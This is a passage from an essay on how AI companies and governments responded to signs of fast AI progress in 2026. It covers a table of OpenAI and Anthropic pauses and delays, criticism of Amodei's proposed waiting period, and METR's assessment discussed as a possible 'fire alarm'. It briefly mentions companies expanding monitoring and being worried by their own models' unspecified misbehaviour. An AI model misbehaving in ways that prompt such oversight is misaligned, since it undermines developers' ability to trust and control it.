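| Who | What they did or proposed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold | It decides when to resume |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It released a successor within about two months |
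| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January | Nobody outside can check the original date |
| Anthropic | Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | It decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt |
| Amodei | Asked Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading companies | Only a proposal |

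PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes OpenAI's pause, during which the company secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. The details about Anthropic come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article that notes how well the announcements suited a company that had just sold shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. The 14-day rule may also be only a small burden on Anthropic, since its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

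David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some basis, because established companies can often bear the cost of audits and delays more easily than new ones. But the plan would require whoever had built a much stronger model to wait, and that would often be Anthropic itself. Sacks's objection is about who gains from the rules, so even if it is correct, it is not evidence about how soon AI will be able to build its successors.

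Governments had begun to respond too. In late November, US senators called for action on AI, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

### Smoke that many people noticed

Like the smoke in the smoke experiment, the signs of danger in 2026 were plentiful, and more people than before investigated them. The Hugging Face incident was a warning shot, because it revealed a larger danger without causing a catastrophe. METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data were ordinary evidence, though unusually strong. None of them was a fire alarm, because no event made it common knowledge that AGI was close or that a particular response was needed.

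METR's assessment came nearest. It combined inside access with a reputation for independence, and within days it had moved several of the best-known forecasters, including the AI Futures Project. But common knowledge requires evidence that everyone can see and knows that others have seen. Readers of the public version could see METR's conclusion but not most of what supported it, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress should subpoena the rest. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

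The new evidence did not bring the forecasters closer together either. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, while Erdil's date for full automation stayed at 2040. The thirteen-year gap is partly due to their different milestones, but it grew by three years. Surveys show little sign of agreement. Researchers in the October Cybernews poll still disagreed about whether AGI already existed. The AI Impacts survey was published in September, but its answers date from before the year's events.

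METR's assessment can't have caused the employees' letter, Amodei's first call for a slowdown or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because all three came before it. Company leaders had already seen much of the internal evidence, and they had their own models' misbehaviour to worry about. They began to change their policies without waiting for outside experts to agree on a date. This is closer to Grace's account of how people respond to risks than to Yudkowsky's, although their measures were modest for a danger that some of them considered months away.
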